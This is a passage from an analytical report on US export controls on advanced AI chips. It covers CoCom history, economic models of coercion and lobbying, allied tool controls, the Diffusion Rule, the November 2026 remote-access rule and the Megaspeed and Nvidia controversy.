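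When each side acts alone, China's export policy harms its opponent more than America's does. One likely reason is that China now supplies about 17 per cent of the military content of world exports, as much as the United States (9 per cent) and Germany (8 per cent) together. When the whole Western coalition joins the United States in restricting exports, American export policy becomes much more powerful than China's.

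Reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. If the same is true of the best American export taxes, their 1.7 per cent improvement in the military ratio falls to less than 1 per cent. Depleting weapons stockpiles doubles the effect of trade policy, because an army that has used up its old equipment depends more on new production.

These results cover all dual-use goods in a hypothetical conflict, so the multiples are rough guides for chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so the US share of that market is far larger than 9 per cent. The simulation also assumes the coalition exists and does not explain why other governments would join it.

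### How one state gets others to comply

In a 2019 article on what they called weaponized interdependence, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect).

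Chip controls use both the chokepoint and panopticon effects. The foreign direct product rule turns American tools and design software into a chokepoint, because TSMC cannot run an advanced factory without them. The requirement that foreign data centres document who owns their customers is closer to the panopticon effect.

Farrell and Newman explain where the power comes from but not how much a state can ask for. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger modelled this in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. A hegemon, meaning a state whose companies supply inputs that others need, makes an offer to foreign companies and governments. They keep the inputs if they take some action that is costly to them and useful to the hegemon, such as dropping a rival's products. If they refuse, the hegemon withdraws the inputs. The target accepts only if accepting leaves it at least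 as well off as refusing, which economists call its participation constraint. In simplified form:

Value with all inputs − cost of the action ≥ value without the threatened inputs

A hegemon can demand no more from a company than the company would lose if the hegemon cut off its supplies and customers. Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington wants a Dutch toolmaker to give up sales to China that earn it \$1 billion a year. Losing American parts would cost the company \$800 million, and losing American customers \$900 million. Neither threat is enough by itself, but together they threaten a loss of \$1.7 billion, so the company complies. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a hegemon's power comes from this ability to combine threats across separate relationships.

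In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a country that expects pressure can buy from other suppliers in advance, at some cost, so that a cut-off would hurt less. Suppose a country spends \$1 billion a year on chips, keeps its budget fixed and again has an *ε* of 3.

| Share bought from the hegemon | Chip costs after a cut-off | Yearly loss, and so the most the hegemon can demand |
|---|---|---|
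| 95% | 4.5 times as high | \$1.50 billion |
| 80% | 2.2 times as high | \$0.80 billion |
| 50% | 1.4 times as high | \$0.35 billion |
| 35% | 1.2 times as high | \$0.22 billion |

Moving the first 15 per cent of purchases elsewhere removes nearly half of the hegemon's power, while a later move of the same size, from 50 to 35 per cent, removes much less. Suppose the first move costs the country \$300 million a year and limits what the hegemon can demand to \$800 million. If the hegemon demands \$1.5 billion, the country diversifies, because it ends up \$400 million better off after the cost of moving. If the hegemon demands \$1 billion, the country stays, because diversifying would save it only \$200 million, less than the move costs.

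The hegemon does best by asking for no more than \$1.1 billion. But its partners have to believe it will stop there, and once they depend on it fully, it is tempted to ask for more. Countries that diversify also harm those that stay, because a hub with fewer users is less useful to each of them. Clayton and his co-authors conclude that each country can gain by protecting itself, but the world ends up too fragmented.

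### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the longest-running test of an allied export control. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 until 1994 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc and, for a time, China. CoCom had no treaty, and officials negotiated its control lists in Paris. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, which suited governments that did not want to advertise their discrimination against Soviet trade.

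The members disagreed most about how long the lists should be. Washington wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole when tension was high, while the Europeans and Japanese wanted to protect ordinary trade. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter list the group had drawn up for China, and others followed. Members could also ask the committee to approve individual sales of listed goods. The United States became the heaviest user of these exceptions during the détente of the 1970s, then stopped supporting them for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. When Washington made the American company Armco give up a contract for a Soviet steel plant in 1980, the French company Creusot-Loire took it over.

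The lists grew as officials' idea of the danger changed. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, argued that the main threat was the export of manufacturing know-how, since a buyer could then make the products itself. The Defense Department responded with a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. Each addition made membership more burdensome for the allies without giving them a new reason to comply.

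In June 1982, the United States forbade European companies to supply a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made by American subsidiaries or under American licences. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the ban in November. The United States could legally punish the companies, but the threat was weak because punishing its main allies in the middle of the Cold War would have seriously harmed its own interests.

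The United States had more success in getting allies to enforce export controls after the discovery in 1987 that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers by selling it milling machines. Congress barred Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary from the American market for three years, and Japan tightened its enforcement.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that allied cooperation will be harder to secure against China than it was against the Soviet Union, because China threatens Europe less directly and buys far more from it. This is a reasonable concern about broad controls, but controls on advanced chips need fewer countries to cooperate. Only a few countries make the chips and the machines used to produce them, and all of them use American technology. CoCom, by contrast, had to coordinate members that each made their own computers and machine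 tools.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, could not coordinate these controls because its 42 members include Russia, it names no target countries, and it leaves every licence to national discretion. The United States therefore made separate deals with the countries whose cooperation it needed.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines

The October 2022 rule stopped American companies from selling advanced chipmaking tools to China while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue. BIS knew the rule would lose its effect unless the Dutch and Japanese governments acted too. Both reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September. Neither government named China in its rules.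 The ASML machines print coarser patterns than extreme-ultraviolet ones, which the Dutch government had already kept from China, but repeated passes can make up much of the difference.

The American rule of October 2023 extended controls to more equipment. Mondaq interprets this as an attempt to match the Japanese and Dutch lists, but the rule also went beyond them. The United States normally claims authority over a foreign product only if American parts make up a certain share of its value, often 25 per cent. The rule lowered that share to zero for some lithography machines, but exempted machines from countries with an equivalent control. The Dutch did not yet control two of ASML's older models, so the company needed American permission to send them to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to those models and regained control of the decisions.

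The December 2024 rules repeated the offer on a larger scale. BIS claimed authority over many foreign-made tools bound for certain Chinese factories, but exempted those from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose controls it regarded as adequate. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. This is close to the bargain in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, but the reward is unusual, since a government that restricts its own companies keeps control over their licences.

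The two governments, which both gave security reasons, may also have agreed with Washington about the danger. But the timing suggests that pressure mattered, at least for the Dutch, who extended their limits to the older machines only after the United States had claimed the right to decide on their export. Agreement was only partial. In the first half of 2024, nearly half of ASML's revenue from new machines came from China, mostly for equipment that the rules still allowed. The second Trump administration has since pressed both countries to stop their companies' staff from servicing machines in Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

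### The Diffusion Rule's tiers

Most countries neither make chipmaking machines nor face an arms embargo. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit how much computing power each of them could have. It exempted 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Germany. Countries in the middle group each had a quota of about 49,900 H100s. A government could earn up to double that by giving Washington security commitments (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

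Two routes avoided the quota. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could also apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), these companies had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

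The quota addressed leakage by limiting how many chips a country could import. If Malaysia can import only 49,900 H100s, Chinese companies cannot rent 200,000 there. But the quota applied regardless of who would use the chips, so it limited a Polish hospital as well as a Chinese-backed data centre. Poland is a NATO member and Israel a close military partner, yet neither was among the 18 exempt countries. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, one reason it gave was the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had treated as second-tier.

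### The November 2026 rule

The rule that replaced it starts from users and routes. By then, Chinese companies that could not import the best chips were renting them nearby. National Law Review describes demand for AI chips falling in China and rising in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. The rule has four parts:

- **Rented computing power.** The licence requirement for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau applies worldwide. Separate data centres that share work count as one.
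- **Five countries.** Advanced chips and servers going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand need a licence. BIS can add countries.
- **Chip factories.** Factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a design is not an AI chip when the designer comes from a listed country, including the five.
- **Repeal.** The Diffusion Rule's tiers, quotas, exemptions and control on model weights are gone.

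The control on rented computing power exempts only commercial recommender systems. The five-country requirement exempts American companies and their subsidiaries. Their suppliers instead report each month the product, the quantity, its total processing performance (TPP) and the parties involved.

WilmerHale points out that the exemption for American companies does not apply to the control on rented computing power. The table shows the results of both tests for hypothetical cases. Each H100 counts as 15,832 TPP, and the Chinese customer in each case uses a tenth of the data centre's capacity.

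| Data centre | Customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | European bank | No, but the supplier reports monthly |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian university | Yes |
| Norwegian company in Norway | Chinese company renting 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) | No |
| Two linked Norwegian sites | Chinese company renting 500 H100s at each | Yes |
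| Norwegian company in Norway | Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s only to rank adverts | No, but it must file a report |

The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a Norwegian data centre bought H100s in 2024 for local customers and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company in 2027, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission, although no chip has moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must warn buyers of this and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. The courts may not accept the whole scheme, because it departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services and because BIS had supported a bill, still not law, to give it power over remote access.

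The threshold of 12 million TPP is low, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a licence. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the threshold corresponds to about one megawatt, a small fraction of the power of a large data centre.

The rule treats some of those outside the two camps more strictly than others. Advanced chip exports to the United Arab Emirates have required licences since 2023, and BIS announced in July 2026 that it was easing its controls on the country. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule still requires licences there but exempts transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. Israeli chip designers fared worse, because the new test for factories grants "authorized" status only to designers from Taiwan and from countries on two lists of American partners.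 Factories need a licence to ship an Israeli designer's advanced chips unless BIS has already approved that designer individually.

BIS judges the five countries by how effective their export controls are and how well their officials cooperate with it on enforcement. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Commerce Department can also respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or adding to the Entity List. A government that refuses to help therefore puts both its chip supply and its access to the American market at risk, a combined threat of the kind Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe.

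### Megaspeed, Singapore and Malaysia

The best-known allegation of leakage concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a major Nvidia customer. American authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Singapore's police and customs began an investigation in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers, and BIS inspected the company's goods and documents that June. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of diversion. These events do not establish that chips reached China.

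Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it was not Singapore's role to implement other countries' export controls, but offered to help American officials inspect companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. Singapore also says its trade figures give a misleading impression. In late 2024 customers billed in Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but deliveries to Singapore accounted for less than 1 per cent, because multinational companies often handle their billing there. The government is most worried about its own companies' supply of chips. The day after the announcement, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, raised the restrictions with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access".

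Cooperation has been uneven in the other direction too. Teo said investigators had received very little help from Supermicro, an American server maker they believed was involved in the transactions, and had told American officials so (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*).

Malaysia has more at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. The figure is uncertain because Malaysia has not required data centres to name their customers. The trade ministry says it does not yet have details of the customers based in China.

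Malaysia's government moved closer to Washington's position both before and after the rule. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips to leave the country. The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reports that analysts at a Malaysian bank hoped this would "placate the US". Days before the November rule, the government announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports. After the rule, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told operators to comply, and after the blacklisting, on his ministry's instructions, they were told not to host or serve the listed companies. But he also said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had re-exported chips, and that the United States should vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia who they were.

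The participation constraint explains this compliance well. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in its worst case, in which disruption lasts six months and a quarter of construction is postponed (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). If Malaysia defied Washington, it could lose the chips for the whole sector and damage its relations with its largest foreign investor.

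The exemption for American companies puts their foreign competitors at a disadvantage that has little to do with China. In Singapore, Singtel needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same building can import with only a monthly report. Singtel expects little effect because its AI service is small and serves only Singapore. In Malaysia, analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the industry to shift towards American customers. American companies can divert computing power too, so the exemption must rest on the belief that BIS can monitor and punish companies more easily at home. It also favours American cloud companies, as a government with a commercial motive would want.

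So far the five countries have few alternatives to American chips. In May 2025, the week after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use them. Her office withdrew the announcement a day later. Huawei could not meet demand in China even in late 2026, so a country that wants AI data centres this decade still has to buy mostly American chips. This dependence lets Washington demand a lot, but it also gives these governments a reason to buy from Huawei when it has chips to spare.

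## Companies, agencies and Congress

BIS issued the November 2026 rule that now constrains data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, but its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. When rival agencies make policy while companies lobby them and Congress supervises them, the result can be a control that no single decision-maker would have chosen.

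### How lobbying loosens an export control

The standard model of lobbying over trade comes from Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's 1994 article "Protection for Sale". Each organised industry offers politicians contributions that depend on the policy they choose, and the government then picks the policy with the highest value of:

$$G=\sum_i C_i + aW$$

*C_i* is the contribution from industry *i*, *W* is general welfare, and *a* is how many dollars of contributions the government would give up for one more dollar of welfare. In a small country, the resulting tariff on good *i*, written *t_i*, is:

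$$\frac{t_i}{1+t_i}=\frac{I_i-\alpha}{a+\alpha}\cdot\frac{z_i}{e_i}$$

*I_i* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not. *α* is the share of the population with a stake in any lobby, *z_i* is home output divided by imports, and *e_i* is the import demand elasticity. Suppose that steelmakers have a lobby, few people have a stake in any lobby, home output is three times imports and the elasticity is 2. The tariff is then 60 per cent if *a* is 4 and 3 per cent if *a* is 50.

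Steelmakers lobby for a steel tariff because each gains millions, while households don't lobby against it because each pays only a few dollars more for a car. For an organised industry that exports, the same formula predicts an export subsidy, which is the opposite of an export control.

Grossman and Helpman did not include security, but we can add it to general welfare. Take the chip monopolist from the earlier example, which sells 29,630 chips abroad at a profit of \$10,000 each, or \$296 million. Suppose each chip does \$12,000 of harm to national security. The total harm is \$356 million, but that is only about \$1 for each American, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist.

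Without a lobby, the government would ban these sales, because the country loses \$59 million on them. With a lobby and an *a* of 4, the government would allow them in return for contributions of at least \$237 million, and the company would rather pay that than lose \$296 million. In general, the government bans the chips only if the harm exceeds (1 + 1/*a*) times the profit.

| Weight on welfare (*a*) | Harm per chip above which the government bans sales |
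|---|---|
| 1 | \$20,000 |
| 4 | \$12,500 |
| 50 | \$10,200 |
| No lobby | \$10,000 |

The model therefore predicts import barriers that are too high and export controls that are too loose. How much too loose the controls are depends on *a*. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American import barriers from the 1980s and found that the government gave welfare many times the weight of contributions. If *a* were 50, the company would have to pay nearly \$3 billion to save \$296 million of profit, so the ban would stand.

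A company can offer investment or a share of its revenue instead of campaign money. In April 2025, the government shelved a planned restriction on the H20 after Nvidia promised new American investment in AI data centres, according to an NPR story relayed in Reuters' *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. Nvidia later agreed to pay the Treasury a share of its Chinese revenue.

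A company can also persuade officials. In *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee 2025), the president recalls wanting to break up Nvidia "before I learned the facts here". If Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, convinced officials that selling chips to China did little harm, then they loosened the control because their beliefs had changed, not because Nvidia had bought influence. To an outsider, the two explanations look the same.

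The prediction is also weaker for AI chips than for most exports, because some American companies gain from the controls. AI developers face weaker Chinese competitors, and cloud companies avoid the licence requirement that now applies to their foreign rivals in Malaysia.

### Who bears the cost

Lobbying is easier when a few large companies bear most of the loss. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper by the economists Emek Basker and Fariha Kamal, found that the controlled share of American exports doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also found that a few very large companies export these goods alongside many much smaller ones. The large companies have enough at stake to pay for lobbyists, and the small ones can benefit without paying.

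Basker and Kamal also measured how a control affects the companies it covers. They used the restrictions that Washington placed on exports to Russia in 2014 as a natural experiment, since these affected some companies and not others. Washington acted because of Russia's attack on Ukraine, so the timing was unrelated to the exporters' performance.

The affected companies became less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia, as the government intended. They also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. One possible reason for these wider effects is that the fixed costs of exporting, such as compliance staff, become harder to justify once a company loses part of its market.

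These results imply that the concentrated loser in the lobbying model loses more, and they are consistent with the share-price losses that the Federal Reserve economists found among suppliers of listed Chinese companies. Workers lose too. But Russia was a minor market for most American exporters, and the 2014 controls did not cover AI chips, so the results are better evidence of the kind of harm Nvidia faces than of the amount.

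### Who resists and who cooperates

Companies in a rising country may respond differently from those in the dominant one. Chen and Evers (2023), in *Wars without Gun Smoke*, argue that businesses can make it easier or harder for a great power to use supply chains as a weapon. In the dominant country, high-value businesses (roughly, those whose technology earns them a large share of a supply chain's profit) tend to oppose economic weapons because they bear the cost. Low-value businesses in the rising country tend to cooperate with their government because they benefit.

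Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day the Biden administration announced it (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Four months later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that US export controls on AI chips had been "a failure". He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent, and that this market would be worth \$50 billion in 2026 (Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*).

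Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the Diffusion Rule had signalled to 120 countries that they could not count on American AI. When the Commerce Department dropped the rule, the Associated Press attributed the decision to complaints from the tech industry and other countries (*Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, carried by ABC News).

But Nvidia had also opposed the 2022 and 2023 rules, and the Biden administration issued them anyway. Chen and Evers's explanation of why the company resists export controls doesn't account for why it sometimes succeeds.

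American toolmakers also object that foreign competitors can take the business they lose. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, finds that American controls reduced American chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Some of Singapore's gain may have gone to American companies, since Applied Materials has factories there.

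ITIF's model of a complete break with China, which the think tank uses to argue for minimal controls, has a similar pattern. Of the \$77 billion in sales that American companies would lose, mainland Chinese companies would gain only \$9 billion, while South Korean companies would gain \$21 billion, EU companies \$15 billion, Taiwanese companies \$14 billion and Japanese companies \$12 billion.

A toolmaker that has already lost its Chinese customers therefore stands to gain if Washington makes the Dutch and Japanese governments stop their companies from selling to China too. One Senate bill would compel those allies to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. High-value companies oppose controls on themselves, but once controlled, they have reason to want the same limits on everyone else.

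Chinese companies' interests differ. Huawei and SMIC gain customers when American chips are unavailable, so they have good reason to cooperate with Beijing. The large internet companies that buy chips have less reason to. Reuters cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least \$16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. When Washington moved to allow H200 sales that December, Beijing summoned ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to ask how many they wanted, while it considered limits on their use (Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*).

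Chen and Evers are right about China's chipmakers, but the country's most profitable technology companies are more like Nvidia in preferring open trade. They can't campaign for it in public, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree with their government.

### Congress pushes for tighter controls

While the White House loosened controls on chip sales to China, members of both parties in Congress tried to tighten them. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which was also moving through Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. Chatham House says the conflicting signals left America's supply-chain partners, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, unable to plan.

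Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He argued that rules on physical shipments still let China use American technology through the cloud. The House passed the bill, according to *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, an Associated Press report published by Global News, but the Senate has not. Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for advanced chips bound for China or have the Commerce Department track chips after export. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

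Legislators can take a stricter position than a president because they win credit for being tough on China and don't have to negotiate with Beijing or deal with its retaliation. But a bill becomes law only if both chambers and usually the president agree, while BIS can write a rule by itself. A company can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages. The lack of a statute is what the lobbying model predicts, but most bills fail even when no lobby opposes them.

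Congress can also apply pressure without legislating. Senators questioned Huang in public on 3 December 2026, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. The Senate Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Such hearings make loose controls politically risky for the officials responsible, which partly makes up for the public having no lobby.

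### "Commerce has the pen"

The most open dispute was over the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury can add a company to the list by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the list.

On 13 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to list Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. "But Commerce has the pen," he told CNBC, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. If he is right, three of the five departments on the committee that votes on listings were in favour, but Commerce's control of the agenda mattered more than their majority.

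Suppose Commerce and Treasury disagree about how strict a control should be on the earlier scale from 0 to 4. Commerce wants 1, which is current policy, and Treasury wants 3. As long as Commerce drafts the proposals, it proposes no change and policy stays at 1. If the president gives the drafting to Treasury, policy moves to 3, even though neither the agencies' preferences nor the danger has changed.

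Several explanations of Commerce's delay are in circulation, and none is proven.

- **Trade peace with China.** IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* relays claims by unnamed people to Axios that Lutnick feared a listing would inflame trade tensions. President Trump suggested something similar when he said that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.
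- **Nvidia's influence.** House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia swayed the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed. A person familiar with the inquiry denied any intervention by the company, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).
- **The criminal case.** In a joint statement, Commerce and the Justice Department said that Justice had taken the lead in a criminal investigation. Agencies sometimes hold back from public action so as not to alert a suspect. But BIS agents had already inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its executive Alice Huang in June 2025, so the company knew.

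The pattern of listings fits the first explanation best. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that Washington had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. Nvidia has no obvious reason to protect CXMT, so a general freeze looks more like a concession to Beijing than a favour to one Nvidia customer.

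Republican critics mostly criticized the Commerce Department. CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reports that Senator Jim Banks of Indiana accused the department of using loopholes to allow sales against the president's instructions. Blaming Commerce Secretary Lutnick let Republicans attack the policy without attacking Trump, who had approved the H200 sales.

### November 2026

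Huang resigned in the second week of November after reports of his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and NPR has not verified it (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). It is not known whether she influenced his lobbying for looser controls.

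Before the scandal, the Trump administration had resisted new rules on foreign access to American AI technology, according to NPR. BIS announced the remote-access rule within a week of the resignation. Bessent had just said that the government had "all the authorities that we need" and only had to use them. BIS's earlier support for Lawler's bill suggests that its own officials were less sure of that.

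The rule cost American companies less than it might have, because the five-country licence requirement exempts them. If chip factories are full, Nvidia can sell an American company the chips that a Malaysian one can no longer buy. In the lobbying model, a company pays to protect its profit, so it has little reason to fight a control that only redirects its sales. The rule also left the terms for direct H200 sales to China unchanged. These two features help explain why the same government could favour chip companies in January and tighten controls in November.

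Nvidia kept its ties to the president. Its board first rejected Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed it to do so. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

On the same day in Washington, Commerce finally listed Megaspeed and six related companies, one of them a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the subsidiary had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. According to the government, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months earlier, so the listing probably did more to answer critics than to block new chips.

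At the Senate hearing, Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with the rules. Lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel had privately contradicted parts of his account, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, likened Nvidia's safeguards to those of a video game chip company (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang raise profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). In the terms of "Protection for Sale", she was accusing the government of having a low *a*, the weight it gives to general welfare relative to political contributions.

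### What the dates of changes reveal

If officials respond to threats, controls should tighten soon after they learn of a new danger. If lobbying drives policy, controls should change after companies hold meetings and run campaigns, and in the direction the companies want. If scandal drives policy, controls should change when a scandal becomes public.

| Change | What came shortly before | In the direction Nvidia wanted? |
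|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licence needed for the H20 | DeepSeek's success and a rush of Chinese orders; Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago | No |
| May 2025: Diffusion Rule dropped | Complaints from companies and foreign governments | Yes |
| July 2025: H20 licences promised | Huang's meeting with Trump in the Oval Office; trade talks with China | Yes |
| January 2026: H200 opened to case-by-case review | Nvidia's campaign; a trade truce with China | Yes |
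| May 2026: licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries confirmed | House committee's bills in April | No |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Huang's resignation | No |

Lobbying came before every loosening of the controls. The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance* describes the Oval Office meeting of July 2025, and Nvidia announced the reversal within days. But Huang was in regular contact with officials throughout 2025, so almost any decision would have followed some meeting. A proper test would compare the weeks after his meetings with other weeks, and the April dinner would count against the idea that his meetings led to looser controls. NPR reported the H20's reprieve on 9 April, but Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it that same day that the chip would need a licence. The July reversal also coincided with a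 deal over rare-earth magnets, which officials gave as the reason.

The timing of export controls is hard to predict from the threats they address. The DeepSeek episode of January 2025 may have hastened the H20 restriction, though officials had been considering one since the Biden administration. The danger of remote access to chips was publicly known by 2025, when Lawler introduced his bill, but the government did not write a rule until late 2026.

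November 2026 is the most informative case, because officials reportedly knew about the problem long before the public did. The New York Times reported that intelligence officials had briefed Trump on Huang's relationship in October 2025, and Axios reported that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce over Megaspeed since that autumn. If those reports are right, the government had most of the information for a year and loosened the rules on the H200 during that time. The difference in November was that voters and legislators found out. The government issued the rule just as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, even though this was an awkward time to anger Beijing.

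The scandal explains the rule's timing much better than its content. The rule contains detailed thresholds, exemptions and definitions, so officials had probably drafted parts of it before Huang resigned. BIS had also tightened the rules on Chinese subsidiaries in May, when there was no scandal.

Publicity may not have been the only cause, since the scandal also sidelined Washington's most effective chip lobbyist for about two weeks. If his absence led to the rule, it should weaken now that he is back, but if publicity did, it should hold for as long as the hearings continue. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat in the House, told NPR that Congress will probably investigate what Trump knew about the affair once her party takes control in January 2027. Companies have until 18 January to send BIS their comments on the rule, and the changes BIS makes in response will be better evidence of which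 explanation is right than the rule's publication date.

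## Bargaining over export controls

Beijing complained that the November 2026 rule on rented computing power broke an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi. Since mid-2025 the two governments had been trading concessions on export controls, much as countries exchange tariff cuts. Economists have a good explanation of why tariff deals work, but it only partly covers chips. What it leaves out helps explain which controls Washington has traded and which it has kept.

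### Why countries swap tariff cuts

Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger set out the standard explanation in "An Economic Theory of GATT" (1999). A tariff raises the price home buyers pay for an import. If the country is a big customer, the tariff also lowers the price foreign sellers receive, because they cut their prices to keep some of their sales. Each government ignores the cost to foreigners, so each sets its tariffs too high.

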